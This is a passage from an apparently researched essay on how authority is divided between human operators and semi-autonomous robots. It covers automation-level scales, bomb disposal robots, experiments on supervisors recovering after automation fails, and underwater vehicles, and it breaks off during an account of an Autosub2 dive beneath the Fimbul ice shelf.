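| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
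| 7 | The computer does the whole job and has to tell the person what it did | The computer acts, then has to inform the person |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked | The computer informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides the person should know | The computer informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

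The operator loses the veto between levels 6 and 7, but an important change comes earlier, between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, nothing happens if the operator stays silent, while at level 6 the action goes ahead, even if the operator is silent only because of distraction.

Level 7 is the last level at which the computer must tell the operator what it did. At level 8 the operator has to ask, and so must first suspect that there is something to ask about. At level 9 the computer does not have to report at all, so the operator could be answerable for an action without ever learning that it took place.

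The rewording of level 6 matters most for operator authority. The original wording guaranteed the operator "plenty of time" to veto an action, whereas a limited time may be too short to use. If a robot on the Moon announces an action and waits ten seconds, the signals to and from Earth take 2.6 seconds, which leaves the operator 7.4 seconds to understand the message and decide. On Mars, the same ten seconds would end before the announcement reached Earth, so a robot nominally at level 6 would in practice operate at level 7.

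Level 1 also changed. In the 1978 version, a computer may still carry out the job once the person has decided everything, but in the 2000 version it gives no help. At the top level, the 1978 computer may still choose to tell the person something, while the 2000 computer ignores the person.

### Criticism and defence of the scale

SUPERMAN's nut program shows that a whole system can be hard to place at a single level. The operator chooses the nut and tells the computer to remove it, which fits level 1 in the 1978 wording. The computer decides by itself whether to make another half turn, which looks like level 7, except that the operator can see the program running and stop it. After a collision, the computer backs away without asking, then waits for permission to continue, as at level 5.

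In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and their colleagues made a broader criticism. They argued that autonomy has more than one dimension and that ranking it encourages designers to treat it as a quantity to increase. In their view, this hides interdependence, the ways in which people and machines rely on each other's work. In the nut program, for example, the computer calculates every position from where the operator put the hand. A designer who thinks only about how much to hand over to the computer may overlook what the operator needs to see to place the hand well.

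The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, reached a similar conclusion in 2012. It found levels of autonomy unhelpful for design because they focus attention on the computer instead of on how the computer and operator work together. It also noted that a system can divide work between operator and computer differently for different functions, and change the division during a mission. The board recommended that the department stop using such levels and examine which decisions should go to people and which to machines at each stage.

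Defenders can reply that the scale can also rate parts of a task, not just whole machines. Parasuraman and colleagues applied it separately to four stages, from gathering information to acting on it, so a system could rank high on one and low on another. They also wrote that automation changes what people do and can create new demands for coordination, which is close to the critics' point. Researchers have also found levels useful in experiments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared different divisions of work between person and computer, partly to see whether intermediate levels would keep operators involved. Such a comparison needs some way to define those levels. The idea of a single spectrum also remains common in teaching. The handbook chapter *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) places direct control at one end and supervisory control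 at the other.

Both sides have a case, because they use the scale for different purposes. The scale can describe a single decision by showing who can stop an action and who will be told about it. But using it to rate a robot or plan its development leaves out most of what the operator has to do.

Sheridan and Verplank predicted in 1978 that computers would replace some human functions and place greater demands on others, so that "the need for improved man-computer interaction will increase, not diminish". This was already true of SUPERMAN. Its operators spent less time moving the arm, but they had to write programs, choose force limits, press the right button and take over an arm that had moved since they last controlled it.

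## 1972 to 2007: bomb disposal robots under direct control

When the British Army deployed to Northern Ireland in 1969, its bomb disposal officers still worked much as they had in the nineteenth century, with one or two men walking up to a bomb and taking it apart by hand. The Provisional Irish Republican Army planted many bombs, some of them set to kill whoever came to disarm them. *The development of the British approach to improvised explosive device disposal* (2015), a Cranfield University thesis, reports that 17 specialist officers and three other team members died doing this work in Northern Ireland, most of them in the early 1970s.

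Colonel Bob Seddon, formerly the Army's most senior bomb disposal officer, recalls in Compston's *Removing Risk with Remote Disruption* (2016) that 1972 was "a very bad year" that accelerated work on robots. That year Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller built a remotely controlled vehicle on the chassis of an electric wheelbarrow. According to *The Very First Bomb Disposal Robot*, it was meant to carry a hook beneath a suspect car so that soldiers could tow the car somewhere safer. The trade website Army Technology reports that operators controlled the first machines with ropes and had to deploy early robots in sight of the bomb and on fairly level ground. Tracks soon replaced the wheels, but the RAF Museum's *Remotec Wheelbarrow Mk.7* notes that the name Wheelbarrow stayed.

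Remotely controlled vehicles had carried explosives long before the Wheelbarrow. Standing Well Back's *Victorian era Bomb basket*, a blog post by a former British bomb disposal operator, traces them to French "land torpedoes" of 1915, which ran on tracks and trailed a control wire. The same writer notes in *Goliath* that early Wheelbarrows delivered explosive charges as often as disabling tools. In 2016, police in Dallas used a robot to deliver an explosive charge that killed a gunman.

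The main tool for disabling bombs was the disruptor, which fires a jet of water fast enough to tear a bomb's battery and timer away from the explosive before the circuit can set it off. *The Evolution of Counter IED* (Barfoot, 2018) explains that the operator had to place the two British models, Pigstick and Hotrod, within several centimetres of the bomb. Soldiers soon mounted them on the Wheelbarrow so that nobody had to carry them to the bomb. According to Seddon, the Mark 1 could be used to look at a device remotely and deliver one disruptor, but it gave the operator a very limited view.

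By 1978 the Mark VII Wheelbarrow had closed-circuit television and arms that could break into a car or through a locked door. Mentiplay reported in *Purchase of robots 'insurance premium'* that New Zealand bought about nine for $154,000, or roughly $17,000 each. Its officers preferred the Wheelbarrow to two more complicated British rivals. They did not expect it to do everything, and their two-man teams also trained to work by hand, connected by telephone. The team recorded each move so that if one man made a fatal mistake, the other would know not to repeat it.

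The British Army's *Engineering Equipment* page says that the Wheelbarrow is "believed to have saved hundreds" of civilian and military lives, but doesn't explain the estimate. Bomb disposal did become safer after the early 1970s, but the Army also developed protective suits and portable X-ray equipment during the campaign. The Cranfield thesis argues that conceptual changes mattered most, as the Army turned the lessons of fatal incidents into rules for approaching a bomb. The effects of the robots and the rules are hard to separate, since one rule was to work remotely wherever possible. Seddon says that British teams suffered more casualties in Afghanistan, where they sometimes could not use robots. That supports the case for the robots, although the terrain and the bombs also differed.

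### Thousands of robots in Iraq and Afghanistan

The American fleet grew much faster than the British one had. Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced* cites a press count of about 150 US military robots in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2004 and nearly 5,000 by April 2007. The military's Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *NDIA Briefing* (2007) gives 162 for 2004, 1,800 for 2005 and more than 5,000 for 2007. The Vindicator's *In Afghanistan, Iraq, robots save American lives* gives 2,400 for the end of 2005, probably because the counts were made on different dates. By 2005 the military was also using robots for mine clearance and security, so not all of these were for bomb disposal.

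Roadside bombs drove demand for the robots. Improvised bombs caused over 70% of American combat casualties in Iraq in 2007, according to a figure cited by Julie Carpenter, who studied bomb disposal teams for her doctorate at the University of Washington. But robots had met resistance at first. In 2006, The Vindicator quoted an official who said that three years earlier he had to beg people to try one.

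Three of the main models, iRobot's PackBot, Foster-Miller's TALON and Remotec's Andros, had cameras and an arm on a tracked base. A 2007 PackBot weighed 42 pounds and had a control range of about 1,000 feet, or 300 metres, according to Aylward's *How many robots does it take?* (2018). A TALON weighed about 85 pounds. StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2007) reports that TALONs had carried out over 50,000 bomb disposal missions in the two wars by April 2007.

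A 2006 briefing for the NDIA, an American defence industry association, reported more than 150 ground robot missions a day and more than a thousand systems destroyed. Some of those systems may have been rebuilt. The U.S. Army's *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives* describes a repair workshop that could rebuild almost any robot from spare parts if the plate with its serial number survived. Each loss also can't be counted as a life saved, because a team without a robot might have blown up the bomb where it lay or gone around it.

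### One call-out, step by step

The steps below show how an American team in Iraq might have handled a report of a roadside bomb in about 2006. They are based mainly on Carpenter's *The Quiet Professional* (2013) and Seddon's account of British practice.

The team stops at a distance from the bomb, normally 100 to 200 metres for a small device. The team leader decides to send the robot, and either the leader or someone else steers it with a joystick. The driver chooses the path and speed from the camera pictures but cannot feel the ground tilting beneath the tracks. An Army specialist whom Carpenter calls Sarah described losing the signal for two or three seconds and no longer knowing which way the robot faced. She would stop, turn the cameras until she had her bearings, and start again.

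During inspection, the driver points the cameras, and everyone on the team can say what they think the device is. American teams treat each member as an expert whose view the leader should hear, but the leader makes the decision. The camera shows only surfaces, so the leader has to infer what is inside a container or under rubble. By 2007, some PackBots also carried Fido, a sensor that detected explosive vapour and displayed a reading to the operator.

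Drivers used the arm to move rubble or pull at a wire. In 2016, Seddon listed improvements since the early robots, including controls that let an operator feel contact. Without such controls, a driver had to judge by eye whether a wire was slack or taut, and could feel less than Goertz's hot-cell operators could decades earlier. An Army sergeant, "Brady", told Carpenter that when the team could not predict what a pull would do, they sent the robot, because losing it was much better than losing a person.

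**Firing the disruptor.** The leader decides where to aim and when to fire. The team's routine requires the leader to describe the procedure to the others first, which gives them a last chance to object. Once someone gives the firing command, nobody can stop the water jet. This is level 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's original scale, because people make all the decisions and the machine only carries them out. The camera then shows the scattered parts, unless the bomb has exploded and destroyed the camera.

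If the robot gets stuck, loses its connection or cannot do the job, the team leader puts on a bomb suit and walks to the device. One leader told Carpenter that the tube used to set off a charge sometimes tangled in the robot, and someone had to go and recover it. At the device, the leader can use both hands, look from any angle and get a much better idea of what is there than the cameras gave. But the explosive is within arm's reach, and the bomber may be watching. Carpenter notes that insurgents observed bomb disposal teams to time an explosion or draw them within range of a sniper.

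The leader therefore has the most authority throughout and also faces the greatest danger if the robot fails. Leaders who give up on the robot too early put themselves at risk, a danger that Lunokhod's commander in Crimea did not face.

### Tool or extension of the operator

Carpenter interviewed 23 current and former US military bomb disposal personnel, whom she recruited in 2011 through social media, flyers and personal contacts. Fifteen had served mainly in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marines. All but one were men. She met nine in person and spoke to 14 over Skype. Each session lasted about an hour, including a questionnaire. She then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

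When she asked them to define a robot, all 23 used words such as "tool", "device" or "machine". Many also spoke of it as part of themselves. An Army sergeant called it "an extension of my hands", and a senior Marine, "Simon", said you could recognise operators by how their robots worked. Some teams gave their robots names and talked to them. Brady coaxed his TALON, Elly, as he worked, though he said he would not much miss a particular robot. He was bothered instead by having to learn the quirks of its replacement.

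The interviewees said that affection for a robot did not influence their decisions. Such affection could have been dangerous if it had made operators reluctant to risk a robot. "Aaron", an Army sergeant, said the most common feelings were anger and frustration. His robots often lost contact, and occasionally one began spinning in circles for no reason he could find.

Carpenter was studying emotion, so the interviews bear on responsibility only indirectly. Both ways of talking about the robot leave the operator responsible for what it does, because people don't blame a tool for being used badly, and they are even less able to disown what their own hands do. Simon said that if the operator was no good, the robot was no good. Teams also acted on this view by writing incident reports, and a Navy team leader described how colleagues went over each mission afterwards and asked what else the team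 could have done.

Aaron's spinning robot is an exception. The driver had not commanded the movement and could not explain it, so responsibility would fall more naturally on the manufacturer, the maintenance staff or the people who chose to deploy an unreliable machine. An operator who regards the robot as an extension of the self may accept blame for these other people's faults.

Carpenter interviewed a small sample of volunteers and relied on their memories instead of watching them work. Operators who prided themselves on staying calm may also have played down any hesitation about losing a robot. The interviews are better evidence of how operators thought about their robots than of how they behaved under pressure.

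### Why direct control lasted

In 2010, Osborn's *Army building smarter robots* reported that the US Army was still working towards a robot that could drive from one point to another without help. Assisted control, such as clicking on a picture to send a robot somewhere, came into use only gradually. There are several plausible explanations for the delay, some stronger than others.

Bomb disposal robots worked so close to their operators that signal delay was negligible, so Ferrell and Sheridan's main argument for supervisory control did not apply. Even the later Wheelbarrow Mark 9 had a range of only 150 metres by cable, 500 metres by optical fibre and a little over a kilometre by radio, according to Pioneer's *Keeping Danger at Bay*. These short distances made direct control possible, but not necessarily the better choice. A Remotec representative told Compston that radio had once been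 so unreliable in and around buildings that operators used fibre instead, which could break or catch in the tracks. A robot that could back out by itself after losing contact would have spared some teams a dangerous walk to retrieve it.

Deception is a stronger reason, because a bomber can redesign a device to defeat a test. Brooks could write his tests for a bolt in advance because bolts stay the same. Carpenter describes bombs with many kinds of trigger and tactics that changed at ever shorter intervals. Barfoot adds that predictable routines made British teams easier to attack, and a programmed procedure would be very predictable. This is a good argument for having a person interpret the device, but a weaker one for having a person steer every metre of the approach or move each joint of the arm. The Mark 9 could move its arm to preset positions while leaving the operator to judge the bomb.

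Firing the disruptor is irreversible, which is a clear reason to leave that decision to a person. That reason alone would still allow a computer to drive the robot and aim the disruptor while the leader decided whether to fire. In practice the tasks were harder to divide because, as Brady's account shows, pulling on an unknown part could set off the bomb just as surely as a badly aimed shot, so moving the arm required almost as much care as firing.

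The teams were also highly trained. One Air Force sergeant told Carpenter that only three of the 30 people who started with him graduated. Since these experts had to be at the scene anyway, a more autonomous robot would not have saved their wages. Their expertise made direct control workable, but driving the robot was a separate skill. Aylward notes that soldiers who moved to a unit with a different model had to learn its controls from scratch.

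The robots were cheap enough to lose only in comparison with a human life. A TALON cost $173,000 in 2007. Two years earlier the US Navy had ordered 150 PackBots for $18.4 million, or about $123,000 each, as Crane reported in *More iRobot Packbot Robotic Infantry Soldiers Headed to Afghanistan and Iraq*. "Rashad", an Army sergeant, told Carpenter that teams used robots because they were "expendable", but a team in the field might not have another. The Navy team leader said that losing one brought him a step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. Low cost helps explain why designers could do without software to keep a robot out of danger, since the Army could repair or replace it, but it does not explain why they left the driving to people.

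The way the Army bought its robots may have mattered as much as any of this. It needed thousands quickly, and a simple machine with a joystick was available. Aylward quotes Bryan McVeigh, the Army's project manager for such robots, who announced a contract for a new model in 2017. McVeigh said the earlier purchases had been right for the mission but had left the Army with more than 7,000 systems that were not very flexible. Many had only one capability and ran on expensive proprietary software, so a program that automated part of the driving on one maker's robot would probably not have worked on another's.

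## 1983 to 2014: experiments on people who supervise machines

Unlike a bomb disposal driver holding the joystick, a supervisor may have to take over from a computer, usually because something has already gone wrong. Psychologists first studied this problem in aircraft and in process industries such as chemicals and power generation, where computers already handled much of the routine control. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London argued that automation could make the operator's job harder. Her argument also applies to robots.

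### Why taking over is difficult

Bainbridge argued that a designer who considers operators slow and unreliable will try to remove them from the system but, as Sheridan had also noted, will leave them the tasks nobody knows how to automate. The designer's own mistakes also remain in the system. The operator ends up with an arbitrary set of tasks, mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

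Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. Experienced plant operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while beginners overshoot and swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only been watching for a long time may perform like a beginner, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy attempt to correct it. Takeovers also tend to happen when the process is behaving abnormally, so they require more skill than ordinary operation.

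Knowledge fades in a similar way. People most easily remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. People who ran plants manually might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

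Bainbridge also cited research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can alert them instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, even a practised operator can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

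Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". Operators were responsible for a process but had no chance to develop the abilities this required. At one plant she knew of, operators working at night would take over the controls by hand unless a manager was there.

She recommended matching the response to how quickly a failure develops. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. If a failure develops over several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If it takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot make that reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Operators could keep their skills by running the process by hand for a short period each shift, or by practising on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen,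 so training has to cover general strategies as well. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can mask it until it is beyond control. An underwater vehicle that compensates for a failing thruster could mask the problem from its operator in the same way.

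In the paper, Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own. She did not claim that automation always makes things worse. She cited work by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better results when people had only one thing to control, but an autopilot gave better results in a complex simulated cockpit.

### Testing recovery after a failure

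Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a supervisor who has lost awareness and skill is slow or wrong when taking over. Endsley, whose definition of situational awareness became the usual one, tested for this problem with Kiris in 1995. They compared five ways of dividing navigation decisions between a person and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend an answer. From least to most automated, the person decided without help, the system gave advice, it acted with the person's consent, it acted unless the person objected, or it decided everything.

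When the expert system failed, people had to decide alone. Those who were less aware of the situation took longer, and how much awareness they had lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working on a problem to passively following the system's solution. Bainbridge had written about supervisors' skills fading, but a single experiment is too short for that to happen to an expert, so supervisors can apparently lose awareness well before they lose skill.

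Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied the same question with a simulated telerobot, a remotely operated robot with some automation of its own. It handled nuclear material, the job for which Goertz had developed his arms. At higher levels of automation, the robot did its routine work somewhat better and operators reported a much lower workload. But they were less aware of what was happening, and they performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take manual control. This is the most direct test of the problem for remotely operated robots, though the participants were students who had no other task to do at the same time.

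An earlier experiment by Endsley and Kaber had given a different result. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, higher levels of automation went with better routine performance, better awareness and a higher workload, but made almost no difference to recovery after a failure. More automation evidently does not always reduce awareness, even in the laboratory.

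Keeping one important decision may help people stay alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which, in one condition, a computer found and identified targets and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In another condition, the whole process was automatic. Participants responded faster in a monitoring task when they kept the release decision. Tracking errors were largest when participants did everything by hand.

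### The four stages and the meta-analysis

The four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens describes which part of a task a computer takes over. The examples use the valve on the seabed.

| Stage | What a computer might do |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Point the camera at the handle and highlight it |
| Information analysis | Combine force and angle readings and conclude that the valve is jammed |
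| Decision selection | Recommend or choose to stop turning |
| Action implementation | Release the handle and move the arm away |

A computer could diagnose the jam by itself and leave the pilot to choose the response, or the pilot could diagnose the jam and the computer could respond automatically.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and her colleagues used the model to combine 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of several studies. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated. Automation counted as greater if the computer did more within a stage or took over a later stage as well. They then compared this ranking with rankings of performance, workload and awareness, using a measure called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside ties, the formula is

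τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Four levels of automation make six pairs. If the more automated condition gives the better result in five of them and the worse result in one, τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means the result always improves with automation, and −1 means it always worsens.

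The table shows the values for the three experiments above and for one by Li, Wickens and colleagues, who tested automation of different stages on a simulated robot arm. For each outcome, the last row gives the average of all the experiments that measured it.

| Experiment | Routine performance | Recovery after failure | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris, 1995 | no value | −0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
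| Endsley and Kaber, 1999 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley, 2000 | 0.32 | −0.41 | −0.78 | −0.63 |
| Li and colleagues | 1.00 | no value | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Average | 0.51 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.29 |

These values measure how consistently a result rose or fell, not by how much. A tau of −1 could describe a loss of two seconds or two minutes, if the differences were statistically significant.

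On average, more automation improved routine performance and made recovery worse. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compared this to felling trees, where a taller tree falls harder. The evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the harm. Sixteen experiments measured routine performance, but only nine measured recovery, and just five of those found that more automation made it worse. Of the 11 that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The statistical tests were also one-sided, so they could detect an effect only in the expected direction. With two-sided tests, the average effects on recovery and awareness would both have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

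The harm seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that included this change, the average for routine performance rose to 0.68, while the average for recovery fell to −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that people keep track of the situation better when they choose the actions themselves. A pilot who reads "valve jammed" has to think about the valve before deciding what to do, but has less reason to if told that the arm has already stopped and moved away.

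They concluded that people should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery is a serious concern. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery at all, and both used students. The recommendation therefore has much less evidence behind it than a reader might assume from the figure of −0.90. The recovery measure also covered only complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the whole task by hand. It provides little evidence about failures that are harder to notice, such as the Girona vehicle's two false reports of success.

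### Do the results apply to experts?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had spent years studying operators in realistic simulators, doubted that the results applied to experienced professionals. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments had used people other than students. One found that automation helped airline pilots with routine work. Another found that it worsened the routine performance of military personnel working outside their speciality. The other two found no effects on anything the meta-analysis recorded. Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, had measured recovery.

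*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported a test with expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at dealing with a failure, and their measured awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

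Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation) that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack model. The model concerns what happens when the computer support itself breaks down or gives wrong instructions. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the support kept working. It would be unsurprising if better support helped people deal with a broken valve.

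They also criticised how the experiment measured awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators did report feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. With only eight crews, the experiment might also have missed a real difference in performance.

Wickens and his colleagues nevertheless accepted that their meta-analysis had included few real operators, and they called its relevance to complex work an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). The objection about the valve is convincing, so the simulator study can't show that experts recover well from failed automation. Evidence that they recover badly is still missing, so the size of the effect is unknown for the trained pilots and drivers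 who operate most remote robots.

### Rescue robots and the second person

Studies of rescue robots indicate that operators do not necessarily stay aware when they control everything themselves. Robin Murphy, a roboticist then at the University of South Florida, had taken small robots to the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001. Her group later studied rescue workers who searched collapsed buildings with such robots, driving them by direct control and looking for victims through the cameras.

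In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke (2004) analysed the conversations of five operators and their teams during a 16-hour disaster drill. The operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than driving it. They struggled to fit the view from a camera near the ground into what they knew about the building. To compensate, they asked teammates for help, compared the picture with what the team already knew, and discussed where to search next.

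Burke concluded that searching with a robot is a job for a team, even though one person can work the controls. A second person can study the picture while the first drives, and may recognise something the driver has missed. American bomb disposal teams worked in a similar way.

The study was small and had no comparison group of operators working alone, so it can't show how much a second person improves the search. It also relied on what people said aloud, which may not fully reflect what they understood. It does show that controlling a robot directly isn't enough to keep an operator aware of the situation. Endsley and Kiris's participants lost track of the situation because they were no longer working on the problem, whereas Burke's operators were working hard and still lacked the information they needed. More control would not have helped the rescue workers, but a better view or a colleague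 might have.

### How many robots one person can run

While Murphy's group saw reasons to put two people on one robot, other researchers wanted one person to run many. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University called the number of robots that a person can run at once "fan-out". In its simplest form, the estimate is

F = N / I + 1

N is the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. I is the interaction time, which is how long the operator must then spend on it. If a robot can work for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the formula gives 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 robots. After spending a minute on the first robot, the operator has 9 minutes before it needs help again, enough to give one minute to each of nine others.

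This works only if no two robots need help at the same time. If three need help at once, the second waits one minute and the third waits two. If all ten do, the last waits nine minutes. The operator can't make up the lost time during quiet periods, because there is nothing to do when no robot needs help.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to estimate the loss. Suppose that neglect and interaction times vary exponentially around averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute. With ten robots, each then waits an average of about two minutes whenever it needs help. About 1.7 robots are waiting at any moment, so the group does the work of about 8.3 robots. The operator is still idle about 17% of the time. Adding robots would reduce that idle time but lengthen the queue.

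Waiting does little harm if a robot can safely stand still, as a rover usually can. An underwater vehicle without a cable may drift or run down its battery while it waits.

The estimate is also too high if the interaction time leaves out the time needed to understand each robot's situation. An operator who turns to a robot after nine minutes has to work out where it is and what it has been doing. If this takes an extra minute, I doubles to 2 and F falls to 5.5. Burke's operators had trouble keeping track of a single robot they were watching continuously, so an extra minute may be too little.

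One remedy is to let a computer help when tasks pile up. Bainbridge described an arrangement by Chu and Rouse in which the computer began making decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was in control. But she also quoted a 1972 observation that people let a computer assign most of the work when loads were light, but often overrode it when loads were heavy.

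Researchers have also tried telling operators when to switch robots. In *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots*, 48 people worked in pairs, and the system alerted anyone who had spent too long on one robot. One version suggested switching to another robot, and the other forced the switch. Neither version changed overall performance, but the suggestions shortened average task times for pairs who had divided the robots between them. Pairs who shared all the robots talked to each other more and reported a lower workload.

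Fan-out also affects an operator's authority. If three robots request permission at once, two of them wait, and the operator still makes all three decisions. But if all three announce actions at once and each goes ahead unless the operator stops it within a minute, an operator who spends that minute on the first robot loses the chance to stop the other two.

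## 1985 to 2014: underwater vehicles with and without a cable

A roomful of people can watch an underwater robot that is on a cable, but one without a cable may be out of contact with people for hours. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), a research centre in Massachusetts, ran both kinds in these years. Pilots on a ship controlled its ROV Jason through a cable, as with the Navy's CURV. Its AUV, the Autonomous Benthic Explorer (ABE), ran on batteries and followed a program.

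### Inside Jason's control room

Jason's cable carried power and commands down and brought video and sensor readings up. David Mindell, who worked on the vehicle as a young engineer before he became a historian, recalls in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (2015) that Jason had only enough computing power on board to switch lights and instruments, run the thrusters and do a little housekeeping. Even when Jason held a constant depth automatically, a computer on the ship did the calculation. An optical fibre allowed the fast control loop, which Ferrell and Sheridan had wanted beside the robot, to run on deck, where engineers could get at the computer.

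The crew worked in a van on the ship's back deck, facing a wall of screens. The pilot flew the vehicle, an engineer monitored its systems and controlled the winch, and a data logger changed the videotapes and recorded what happened. The ship and robot had to move together, so the navigator could move the ship a few metres with one click. The chief scientist usually sat directly behind the pilot and directed the dive. The van had room for ten or twenty other people.

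These people talked constantly about what the cameras showed. Mindell thought the conversation did as much as the pictures to make them feel present on the seabed. If someone bumped his chair, he might believe for a moment that the robot had hit a rock. In *Countering singularity sensationalism* (2015), the roboticist Ken Goldberg retells a story from Mindell's book about a crewed dive in 1977. The oceanographer Robert Ballard noticed that a biologist beside him had turned away from the window to watch the television picture, which gave a better view. Ballard realised that he could see the same picture from a ship.

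Authority in the van was therefore divided, much as it was among the Lunokhod crews, but everyone saw the same live picture and could object before the pilot acted. Mindell's account relies on his memory as an insider rather than on measurements, but it fits Burke's finding that rescue teams understood a robot's surroundings by discussing them.

### Working by sound

The British Autosub, built in Southampton, had no cable and sent its crew short acoustic messages containing little more than a dozen numbers, such as depth, height above the seabed, heading, speed and battery voltage. The crew could track it acoustically up to about 3 km away. Beyond that, they had only an emergency beacon, which normally chirped once every ten minutes and which they could hear up to 26 km away.

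The chirp told them how far away the vehicle was:

d = c × (tᵣ − tₛ)

Here c is the speed of sound in water, tₛ is the time the beacon sent the chirp and tᵣ is the time it arrived. Distances measured from three places give a position. The method depends on accurate clocks. Autosub's crew once found that the beacon's clock had drifted by 1.72 seconds. Uncorrected, that drift would make each distance wrong by about 2.6 km.

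ABE worked in a similar way. Dana Yoerger, one of its designers, wrote that it usually surveyed until it finished its program or ran down its batteries, after 15 to 30 hours and 20 to 30 km. It could follow a set course and avoid hitting the terrain. WHOI later built its replacement, Sentry, which was also designed to move slowly over rough ground.

### How a crew plans and stops an AUV dive

Operators make most of the decisions in an AUV dive before the launch. Keith Nicholls's *JR097 Cruise Report* (2005) describes how the Autosub team planned a trip beneath the Fimbul ice shelf, a floating edge of the Antarctic ice sheet. They used seismic soundings of the ice and seabed to choose waypoints and a height for each leg. The vehicle would go in at 150 metres above the seabed, turn around after about 25 km and come back higher up so that its sonar could map the underside of the ice. The team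 put the final waypoint further from the ice than the starting point in case the vehicle's position estimate was wrong. When the vehicle came back, the estimate was off by about 400 metres.

The program also included limits in case something went wrong. In a trial that week, the crew loaded the wrong version of the mission, and the vehicle set off northwards as soon as it dived. A time limit in the program made it surface an hour later.

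An AUV has abort rules for serious faults. Autosub's abort system released a weight so that the vehicle floated up. It also lowered the beacon on a 15-metre cable and made it chirp every minute instead of every ten minutes. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) includes a fault log for Autosub's successor, Autosub3. The log records one abort after the vehicle went deeper than its limit and another after the release system had been unable to contact the depth controller for 403 seconds. These rules make sense in open water, because a vehicle on the surface can report its position and wait for a ship.

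After launch, Autosub circled near the starting point while the crew checked its readings, and it left only when they sent an acoustic start command. This corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts only if a person approves. The crew could also stop a mission with an acoustic signal, but only from close range. In a 2006 trial, Autosub3 headed north by mistake just before diving, and the ship had to chase it at 9 knots to get near enough to stop it. The ship could have managed only 6 knots if its acoustic equipment had been on a towed body, as in some other set-ups.

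A stop command also relies on the crew understanding what they see. On another trial, someone had entered a couple of waypoints in the wrong place, and the crew ended the mission early because they thought Autosub3 was missing its waypoints.

### Autosub2 under the Fimbul ice shelf

Autosub2's first trip under the Fimbul ice, on 13 February 2005, went well. Three days later the team sent it back on a slightly different course. While it circled, one reading showed a tail fin at a steeper angle than they liked, so they repeated the reading and got a normal value. They sent the start command at 07:48. By 08:23 they had heard four more chirps from the vehicle, each from further away, and tracking showed it on course at the right speed. Five minutes later they pulled in the listening equipment so that the ship could leave for other work.

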